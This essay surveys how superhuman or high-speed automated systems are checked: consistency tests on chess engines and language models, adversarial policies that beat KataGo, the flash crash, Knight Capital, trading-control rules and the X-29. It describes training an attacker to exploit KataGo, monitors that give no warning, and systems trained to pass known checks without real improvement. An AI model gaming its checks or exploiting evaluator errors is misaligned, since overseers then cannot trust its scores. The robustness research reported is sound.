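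Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to Leela, the open-source chess program:

- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- *Board transformations.* Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.
- *Position mirroring.* If White and Black swap positions, and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
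- *Recommended moves.* An evaluation is supposed to assume best play, so it should stay about the same after Leela's own best move.

Three of the tests used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The transformation tests needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they used 200,000 randomly generated positions with eight pieces each. Leela examined 400 continuations per position, which is enough for superhuman play. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a gap of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale. The table gives the share of cases in which two scores that should have matched differed by more than each amount listed.

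| Test | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Not all the small gaps in the recommended-move row are errors, because estimates normally drift a little as a game becomes clearer. The large gaps are errors, but they are rare, occurring in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance. A person can work out that the second estimate is right, because the rook move lets White force checkmate. The check alone could not have shown which estimate was wrong,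 but it picked out a position worth examining from hundreds of thousands.

Leela's failures fell slowly as it searched more. Eight times as much search reduced them by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a gap counts as a failure. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, a hundredfold reduction would take somewhere between 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

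A deliberate search found more of Leela's worst errors than random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues started with 1,000 random positions and measured how much Leela's score changed when they rotated each board by 180 degrees. They kept the positions with the largest changes, swapped pieces between them, altered them slightly at random, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting afresh. After 50,000 positions, the score had changed by more than 0.75 in 0.09% of them, compared with 0.01% of a random sample of the same size. The gain applied only to the largest changes. The random sample contained more of the tiny ones, because the search wasn't designed to find those.

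### Retests, and what a clean result is worth

The same kind of check had found many discrepancies in Stockfish, the most widely used chess engine. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) examined how much they mattered. The original test had let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead, often in random or artificial positions. Four strong players interviewed for the paper all said that ten was too shallow for any use. When Stockfish looked 20 half-moves ahead in 21,000 positions from real games, discrepancies larger than about a third of a pawn almost disappeared. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, each position had a depth beyond which the two evaluations agreed.

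Martin and colleagues also traced the cause. When the board is reflected, Stockfish lists the legal moves in a different order, so it explores them in that order and has a different estimate when it stops. Forcing the same order removed most of the differences. They conclude that the discrepancies result from how such engines search rather than from a bug.

That answer is fair for a programmer looking for faulty code, but less reassuring for someone relying on the evaluation. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns. With the colours swapped, it put the same advantage at 2.17 pawns, which is usually enough to win. At least one evaluation was badly wrong. The retest suggests that users could apply the check by analysing both versions of a position and searching deeper whenever the evaluations disagree. The retest did not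 include Leela, whose failure rates date from 2023.

Language models, which are much weaker at chess, do far worse. Hu and colleagues tested six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees. No model scored both positions within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. Models often wrongly rejected the rotated position as illegal. Averaging only over pairs with two ordinary scores would have hidden most of these failures, because one model gave two such scores for only 32 of the 500 pairs. Refusals and failed answers should therefore be counted.

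Across four other tests, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent of the six models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to Stockfish's evaluations. A program can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a program that scored every position as 0, a dead draw, would pass all four of the tests that Leela failed. The check on Thompson's endgame table was stronger because it covered every position and started from checkmates, whose value is certain under the rules, but neither is possible for the whole of chess.

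Fluri and colleagues similarly warn that their method can find nothing even when bugs exist. They also warn about training programs to pass the checks. When they instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of questions to 2.9%, but results on two other consistency checks did not improve. A developer who trains a system on a known list of checks may likewise get one that passes those checks without becoming more consistent in general.

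### A weak player that beats KataGo

A consistency check tests a program's answers one small group at a time. The other approach is to find an opponent that beats the program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program.

KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves from those games, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move. It could run the network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

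The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game left the attacker ahead under the scoring rules in use. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues closed the loophole with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games.

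They ran the same training again on the repaired program. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own, and then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches, measured in *visits*, roughly the positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than any human, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

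Even amateurs can beat this attacker, which plays Go poorly but exploits one weakness in KataGo. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones. An overseer watching that estimate would have seen nothing wrong until it was too late to act. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, analyses one game in which a person with a few months' experience might have found the moves that would have saved the stones.

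People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help against the strongest program on a public Go server. *Human games*, another page of the website, records that he won 14 of 15. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other top programs, so the weakness is more likely to be shared than peculiar to KataGo, and an attacker can practise on a public program before taking on a private one.

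Rotating the board would probably not have exposed the weakness, because the rotated position would still contain the ring. Enthusiasts and professionals had worked with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it in this way.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched only lightly. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

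Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each time by training new attackers against the defended program:

- *More practice on known positions.* They took KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of this practice as the May 2023 version.
- *An arms race.* They trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
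- *A different kind of network.* KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. They built a new program around a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

Including the May 2023 result, the new attackers did as follows.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
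|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attackers captured rings. The exception, which had a 91% win rate, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and exploited a rule against repeating positions. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the board*, confirmed that the attacks on the nine-round and transformer programs were still ring attacks. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but programs that learned to handle one kind of ring did not reliably handle the next.

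The defences did help. After nine rounds KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers, and the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The attacker that won 42% at 65,536 visits took about a quarter as much computing to train as the defended program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

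In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combine the two designs in one network, which cut the original attacker's success rate from about 70% to 24% over 720 games that began from ring positions. But they did not train a new attacker against it. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well against the original attacker, including the transformer program, which lost only 2.5% of games to it at 512 visits.

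The newest KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates were not measured on the versions people use now. The finding that has held up so far is that old attacks alone do not seriously test a defence.

### What a track record leaves out

Suppose a program loses a share *f* of its games against ordinary opponents and a share *w* against opponents who know its weakness. If a share *a* of all opponents know it, the program's overall loss rate is

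(1 − *a*)*f* + *aw*.

Before the attack existed, practically no opponents played that way, so KataGo's results showed how often it lost to ordinary opponents but not how often it would lose to the attack. More games would not have helped. If a program won 100,000 games in a row against ordinary opponents, a standard statistical rule would put its loss rate against them below about 0.003%, but its loss rate against the attack could still be 97%. If 1% of its opponents then learned the attack, the same unchanged program would lose about one game in a hundred, and if all of them did, it would lose nearly every game.

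A track record therefore measures average performance under past conditions and sets no limit on how bad the worst case can be. This matters more when something is searching for the worst case. A drone's good record in varied weather is useful evidence about its next flight, because gusts aren't chosen to make it crash. A human opponent, however, studies a program's past games to look for weaknesses. An automated planner can have the same effect, even without harmful intent, if it tries thousands of plans and keeps the one that an evaluator scores highest. Some of the highest scores may be the evaluator's mistakes, much as the search through Leela's positions collected its worst errors.

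Go programs could be unusually fragile, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all the programs attacked learned by playing against themselves, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this left them with too little variety. Other training methods, such as playing against a large population of different opponents, might work better. But Go should be one of the easier domains for building a reliable program, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and on average the programs play far better than people.

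Where perfect play is known, researchers can count errors directly. *Analyzing KataGo*, a University of Alberta thesis, tested KataGo against a program that solves certain positions exactly, and KataGo succeeded 90.8% of the time. No such solver exists for a full-sized board, and Tseng and colleagues instead measure how much computing it takes to train an opponent that reliably wins. For the original KataGo, it took 14% of the computing used in KataGo's own training. An overseer can ask for the same figure alongside a system's win rate, and ask how hard anyone has tried to beat the system with less computing.

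## Trading algorithms: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

A chess or Go program faces one opponent at a time, but in a financial market thousands of programs trade with one another, and each firm can approve only its own. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' share prices, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall, which became known as the *flash crash*. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software.

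Knight's program did something its owners never intended, but most of the programs involved in the flash crash seem to have worked as designed, which makes that kind of event harder to guard against.

### Trading faster than anyone can approve

An exchange keeps an *order book*, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A seller in a hurry accepts the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on down the list. A large sale therefore lowers the price a lot if few offers to buy are waiting. Traders call the quantity on offer the *depth* of the market.

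High-frequency trading firms use programs to buy and sell all day while holding very little at any moment. They earn money partly by acting as go-betweens for buyers and sellers who arrive at different times, and partly by reacting first when a price is about to change. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied these firms in the market for the E-mini, a contract traded in Chicago whose value is $50 times the S&P 500 share index. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Those 16 made up about a third of the trading volume on the three days before the crash. In the second after they bought, the price rose on average by 17% of its smallest possible step, or about $2 on a contract worth more than $50,000.

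Such small gains go to the fastest trader. Chicago is roughly 1,100 kilometres from Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey, a distance light covers in under four milliseconds. A person takes about fifty times as long to react. The trades are also too numerous for a person to review. Kirilenko and colleagues' figures work out to about 9,700 trades per fast account in a session of less than seven hours. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each trade would need 27 hours to review one account's day, even without looking at the orders the program cancelled.

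People therefore approve the program and its limits in advance, watch the running totals, and keep the power to switch it off.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees contracts such as the E-mini, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares. They released their joint findings in September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists these findings, and Kirilenko and colleagues quote the main narrative.

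Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets since morning, and buyers were pulling back. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC official's account of the inquiry, gives the number of E-mini contracts that traders were offering to buy.

| Time in New York | Contracts on offer to buy |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | about 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | under 50,000 |
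| 2:40 | about 15,000 |
| 2:45 | about 1,000 |

For most of the day, the offers nearest the current price stayed as plentiful as before, so anyone who watched only those would have missed the decline.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its portfolio against a fall in share prices. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Anyone at the company could have understood this rule, but it used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

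During the flash crash, high-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 E-mini contracts, so they soon sold what they had bought, often to one another. According to the joint report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly before the low. That was nearly half of all trading at the time, yet it increased their holdings by only about 200 contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market.

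By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard detects cascades of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange pauses trading but still accepts new orders and cancellations, then reopens with an auction like the one that starts the day. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

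Individual shares were still falling. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent price came from a *stub quote*, a placeholder that a firm posts when it must quote a price but does not want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

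SEC staff asked trading firms why they had stopped buying. The firms said that prices were moving too fast, that they had hit their own limits on losses and positions, and that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade on wrong data, and they did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right. Berman had expected to hear about technical conflicts between exchanges. When Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, about $25 million of buying would have covered the next minute's trades. Those buyers did not appear, and the shares fell until they were down 36%, then rebounded by more than 25% in five minutes.

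### Whether each program worked as designed

The best evidence that the fast traders' programs behaved normally comes from Kirilenko and colleagues. For each second of trading, they related the change in these traders' combined holdings to the price change in that second and in each of the 20 seconds before it. The relationship during the fall did not differ significantly from the relationship at other times. The programs kept their holdings small and sold quickly, as they always had. The slower intermediaries, called market makers in the study, did change their pattern.

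A finding of no significant change doesn't show that nothing changed. The fall lasted about 800 seconds, and its last few seconds mattered most. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. On a calm morning, with buy orders for 100,000 contracts, a sale of that size would hardly have mattered. Berman reports that in the stock market, high-frequency firms moved from neutral to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in line with everyone else, and traded much less afterwards.

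The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that its safeguards "operated as designed" and that the fund's orders were legitimate and in line with market practice. CME Group had an interest in saying so, but the joint report also describes the pause as working. The trading firms' private cut-offs worked too, in that each protected its owner from bad data or large losses, but together they removed buyers from the market when it had too few.

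The sell program reached its goal, completing the fund's sale in about twenty minutes. In the terms used for the racing drone, the plan was sound but its side effects were unsafe. Reading the 9% rule would not have revealed those effects, because they depended on how other firms' programs would respond. Testing the rule against old price records would not have helped much either, since recorded prices don't react to new sales. The fund needed either a simulated market in which other traders respond or a limit that stopped the program when the price fell too far.

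### Disputes over the cause

CME Group objected to the emphasis on the fund. The fund's orders made up less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising again. The fund could still have been important. Its program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled, 9% of the last minute's trading would be only 4.5% of the current minute's. Share of volume is also a poor measure of importance when most of the volume comes from contracts changing hands repeatedly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought during the fall. The fund sold about 35,000 in the same period. If it had stayed out and everyone else had behaved the same way, that gap would have disappeared.

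But others might have behaved differently. Berman argues that the sale affected prices mainly by changing what others did, after a delay of some minutes, which is why its individual trades don't line up with price moves.

In 2015 the US government accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of *spoofing*, an illegal way of making sellers look more numerous than they are. Sarao, who worked from London, used a program that placed four to six very large offers to sell E-minis a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never led to a trade. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for over four hours on the day of the crash and changed its orders more than 81,000 times. Its orders made up 20 to 29% of all offers to sell before Sarao cancelled them at 2:40. Sarao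 pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016 and admitted contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They analysed the E-mini order book to the millisecond and found little or no relationship between order imbalances far from the current price and later price changes. They concede that some firm's program could have responded to such imbalances by withdrawing from the market, and nobody can now rule that out. Their paper appeared before the guilty plea, but the plea mostly settles what Sarao did and intended, not how prices would have moved without his orders.

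Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to a breakdown in trading between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheap compared with the shares it tracks, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares. If they stop doing this, a large seller in one market can rely only on the buyers in that market. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood, and CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

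The argument is hard to settle because nobody can rerun the afternoon with one participant removed. Aldrich and colleagues note that researchers don't have the specifications of the programs that were trading. Their simulation suggests that the chance of another crash depends on something no single firm controls, the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting offers to investors who trade for longer-term reasons.

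Sarao's program did what he wanted, but its behavior was not acceptable. Aldrich and colleagues also found late trade reports, which may have been a real malfunction. But most of the proposed explanations don't require a fault in the fund's program or the fast traders' programs. Each firm could have checked its own software perfectly and still contributed to a crash that none of them had approved.

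### How Knight Capital lost control of its orders

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes Knight's failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Knight's order-routing program, SMARS, split each customer's order, the *parent*, into smaller *child* orders and sent them to different exchanges. SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would now have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

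None of this mattered while Power Peg was unused. In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the same *flag*, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

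Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled orders under the new scheme correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for each parent order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

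Knight's technology team looked for the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which would have been reasonable if the new code was at fault. But those servers still had Power Peg on them, so incoming orders began to activate it there too.

After about 45 minutes, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, it was *short* by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

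### What a limit on total positions would have saved

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Its unwanted long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average.

Knight put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order into a holding account with a maximum position of $2 million. At the average pace, the errors would have reached that limit in under one second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

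The final loss was about 6.9% of the total position. If a smaller position had lost the same share of its value, an automatic limit would have had roughly these effects.

| Limit on total positions | Time to reach it at the average pace | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
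| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The times are rough, because the errors probably built up more slowly before staff removed the new code from the other servers. The limit would also have had to count orders sent but not yet completed, which Knight's existing position limits ignored, and to add bought and short positions together. Subtracting one from the other, as a firm might to measure its exposure to the whole market, gives only $350 million.

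A $2 million limit on all of Knight's trading would have halted a firm of its size every morning. The limit made sense for the holding account, where a large position usually means that something has gone wrong. The SEC mentions another missing control, a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. This is a consistency check like those applied to chess programs. The completed child orders should never exceed the number of shares in the parent order, and this can be checked without knowing the right way to trade them.

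Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Unlike an aircraft in flight, an order router can stop, so disconnecting SMARS would have ended the errors even if nobody knew their cause. Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought by then.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

A US rule already required most of the safeguards Knight lacked. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders exceeding a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the firm. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because they have an unusual price or size or duplicate earlier orders. The firm must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

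Knight's compliance department had reviewed the controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

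The European Union's equivalent, known as RTS 6, has applied since 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. It is more specific about the software:

- Firms must test a trading program away from the live market before they use it or substantially change it.
- Limits on price, value and quantity apply to every order. A further control switches off a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a named member of staff turns it back on.
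- A *kill function* must be able to cancel all of a firm's uncompleted orders immediately.
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.
- Each year, the firm must assess and validate its own systems, including a stress test at twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

The limit on repeated trades would have suited Knight's case best, because it works without anyone having to react. Even if an alert had come after five seconds, Knight would already have made about 7,400 trades and taken on some $12 million in positions at its average pace.

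Controls like these would probably have allowed the sale that preceded the flash crash. The fund meant to sell 75,000 contracts, could afford to, and sold them in small orders. CME Group's checks on credit and order size were running that day and did not block the orders. A firm's controls can monitor only its own trading, so it is up to the exchanges to detect when the whole market is running out of buyers.

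### Price bands, halts and the rush to sell first

In 2010, exchanges had rules for halting the whole US market, but the flash crash didn't trigger them because the Dow fell about 9% at its worst and the first threshold was 10%. Within months, the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved by 10% in five minutes. Berman reported about a dozen pauses in the first few months and wide support in the industry for something more flexible.

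That became the *limit up–limit down* system, which began in 2013. Exchanges refuse trades in a share at prices outside a band around its average over the last five minutes. For large companies, the band is usually 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The 15-second wait lets a brief spike correct itself without a halt, and the band rules out trades at one cent. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally brings a 15-minute market-wide halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

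Price bands would have been a weak defence against Knight's error. The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight made over a fifth of the trades and helped move the price by more than 5%. Knight built up unwanted positions in another 79 stocks with less effect on the market.

The five-second pause is the best-known evidence that halts work. The price had been falling for minutes and recovered almost as soon as trading resumed. CME Group says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders, and the joint report also credits it. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of completed trades appeared in the public record later and later as the price fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this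 idea preliminary, and Berman's interviews are evidence against it, since most firms that supplied offers to buy and sell took prices directly from the exchanges. The pause may also have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

An older objection to halts is what economists call the *magnet effect*. Suppose the market has fallen by 6%, and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 7%. An investor who had planned to sell tomorrow may sell now for fear of being locked in, and if many do the same, they trigger the halt. This looks like what happened in China in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the rule's first day and again three days later, when it fell from the first to the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities then suspended the rule. Prices might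 have fallen anyway, but putting the two thresholds so close together gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly.

Traders had much less reason to rush to trade before the Chicago pause, because it lasted only five seconds and its trigger depended on stop orders that other traders could not see.

Longer halts have a mixed record. The US market fell to the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It never fell to the 13% threshold, although a strong magnet effect might have pulled it there. But on three of the four days it closed below the level at which it had halted. Neither fact shows what would have happened without the halts, because there was no market without them to use as a comparison.

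Coordinating the pauses also matters. In 2010, the E-mini paused while shares kept trading, and each trading firm's own cut-off took effect at a different moment. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. A common halt at least stops everyone together, so a firm can take time to check its data without leaving the others with fewer buyers.

### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

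In August 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined how well firms that trade with their own money comply with RTS 6. According to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*, the review covered ten firms of different sizes and found improvements since a similar review in 2018, but also material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and the detection of market abuse. The law firm Linklaters, in *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, reports that compliance varied significantly and that some policies were out of date. In a reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA disclosed that it had asked two of the firms for attestations, or formal assurances that they would make progress.

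*UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the quality of firms' annual self-assessments was one of the improvements. Knight is a reason to be careful with that finding, because it also had a written assessment and a certificate signed by its chief executive, and neither covered a failure of the order router. A regulator would learn more by asking a firm to trigger a fault in a test system and show how many orders go out before the controls act.

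EU regulators have had trouble applying the rules consistently. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued guidance to national supervisors on pre-trade controls, testing, governance and the outsourcing of trading systems, where their practices had diverged. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) draws on a joint review of pre-trade controls that national regulators carried out in 2024.

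JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any one feature of an order, such as its price or timing, even if a person intervenes elsewhere in the process. A firm that adds someone to press "confirm" must therefore still meet the requirements on testing and limits.

The guidance also discusses AI, because firms now use it widely in trading, and connects the trading rules with the EU's AI Act. RTS 6 requires new tests when a firm substantially changes a program, but a program that keeps learning from the market can change a great deal without anyone installing an update. Its last test was then run on an earlier version. Limits on positions and orders avoid this problem because they apply to whatever the program does, however it has changed.

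## Aircraft that need a computer to stay in the air

The X-29, an experimental American jet, first flew in December 1984. NASA (2021) describes its design as highly unstable, with three computers working in parallel to supply artificial stability. A trading firm can disconnect a faulty program and then add up its losses, but disconnecting the X-29's computers in flight would probably have destroyed the aircraft within about a second. Although no pilot could have done the computers' job, engineers still had to decide whether the aircraft could fly, and then how fast and how low.

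### Faster than a pilot can correct

In a conventional aircraft, a gust that lifts the nose also produces extra lift behind the centre of gravity, which pushes the nose back down. To keep such a stable aircraft level, the tail usually has to press downwards, so the wings must carry that load as well as the aircraft's weight. The X-29 had small wings near the front instead. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) explains that this saved both the weight of the tail and the downward force. But a gust that lifted the nose then produced extra lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which pushed the nose up further.

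*Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) compares the X-29 with two earlier unstable aircraft. The extra lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity by 5% and 8% of the wing's average front-to-back width in those aircraft, and by nearly 40% in the X-29. At the most demanding combination of speed and altitude, a disturbance doubled every 140 milliseconds. An uncorrected error of a tenth of a degree would reach 14 degrees in one second, if the aircraft did not break up first.

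A pilot takes a fifth of a second to react to a disturbance, and in that time it grows to 2.7 times the size the pilot saw. It keeps growing while the control surfaces, the hinged panels that steer the aircraft, move into position. The X-29's computers corrected the nose 40 times a second, so a disturbance grew by only 13% between corrections.

Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, which supplied the X-29's control hardware, compares stabilising the aircraft without a computer to balancing a broomstick on one hand. Shorter sticks fall faster, and Stein estimates that people can follow changes of up to about two cycles a second, which makes sticks shorter than about 45 centimetres very hard to balance. The X-29 at its worst was equivalent to a stick about 40 centimetres long with all its weight at the top. Someone with practice might balance that for a while in a quiet room, but a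 pilot would have had to do it for a whole flight, through controls that respond late, while also keeping the aircraft on course.

### How engineers approved the X-29

The engineers began with a mathematical model of the aircraft and its control system. Since any model is partly wrong, they calculated how wrong it could be before the aircraft became unstable. Two measures are standard:

- *Gain margin* is how much stronger or weaker the response to the controls can be than the model predicts. The usual requirement is 6 decibels each way, meaning twice or half the predicted strength.
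- *Phase margin* is how much extra delay the system can absorb. Engineers express it as an angle, and the usual requirement is 45 degrees.

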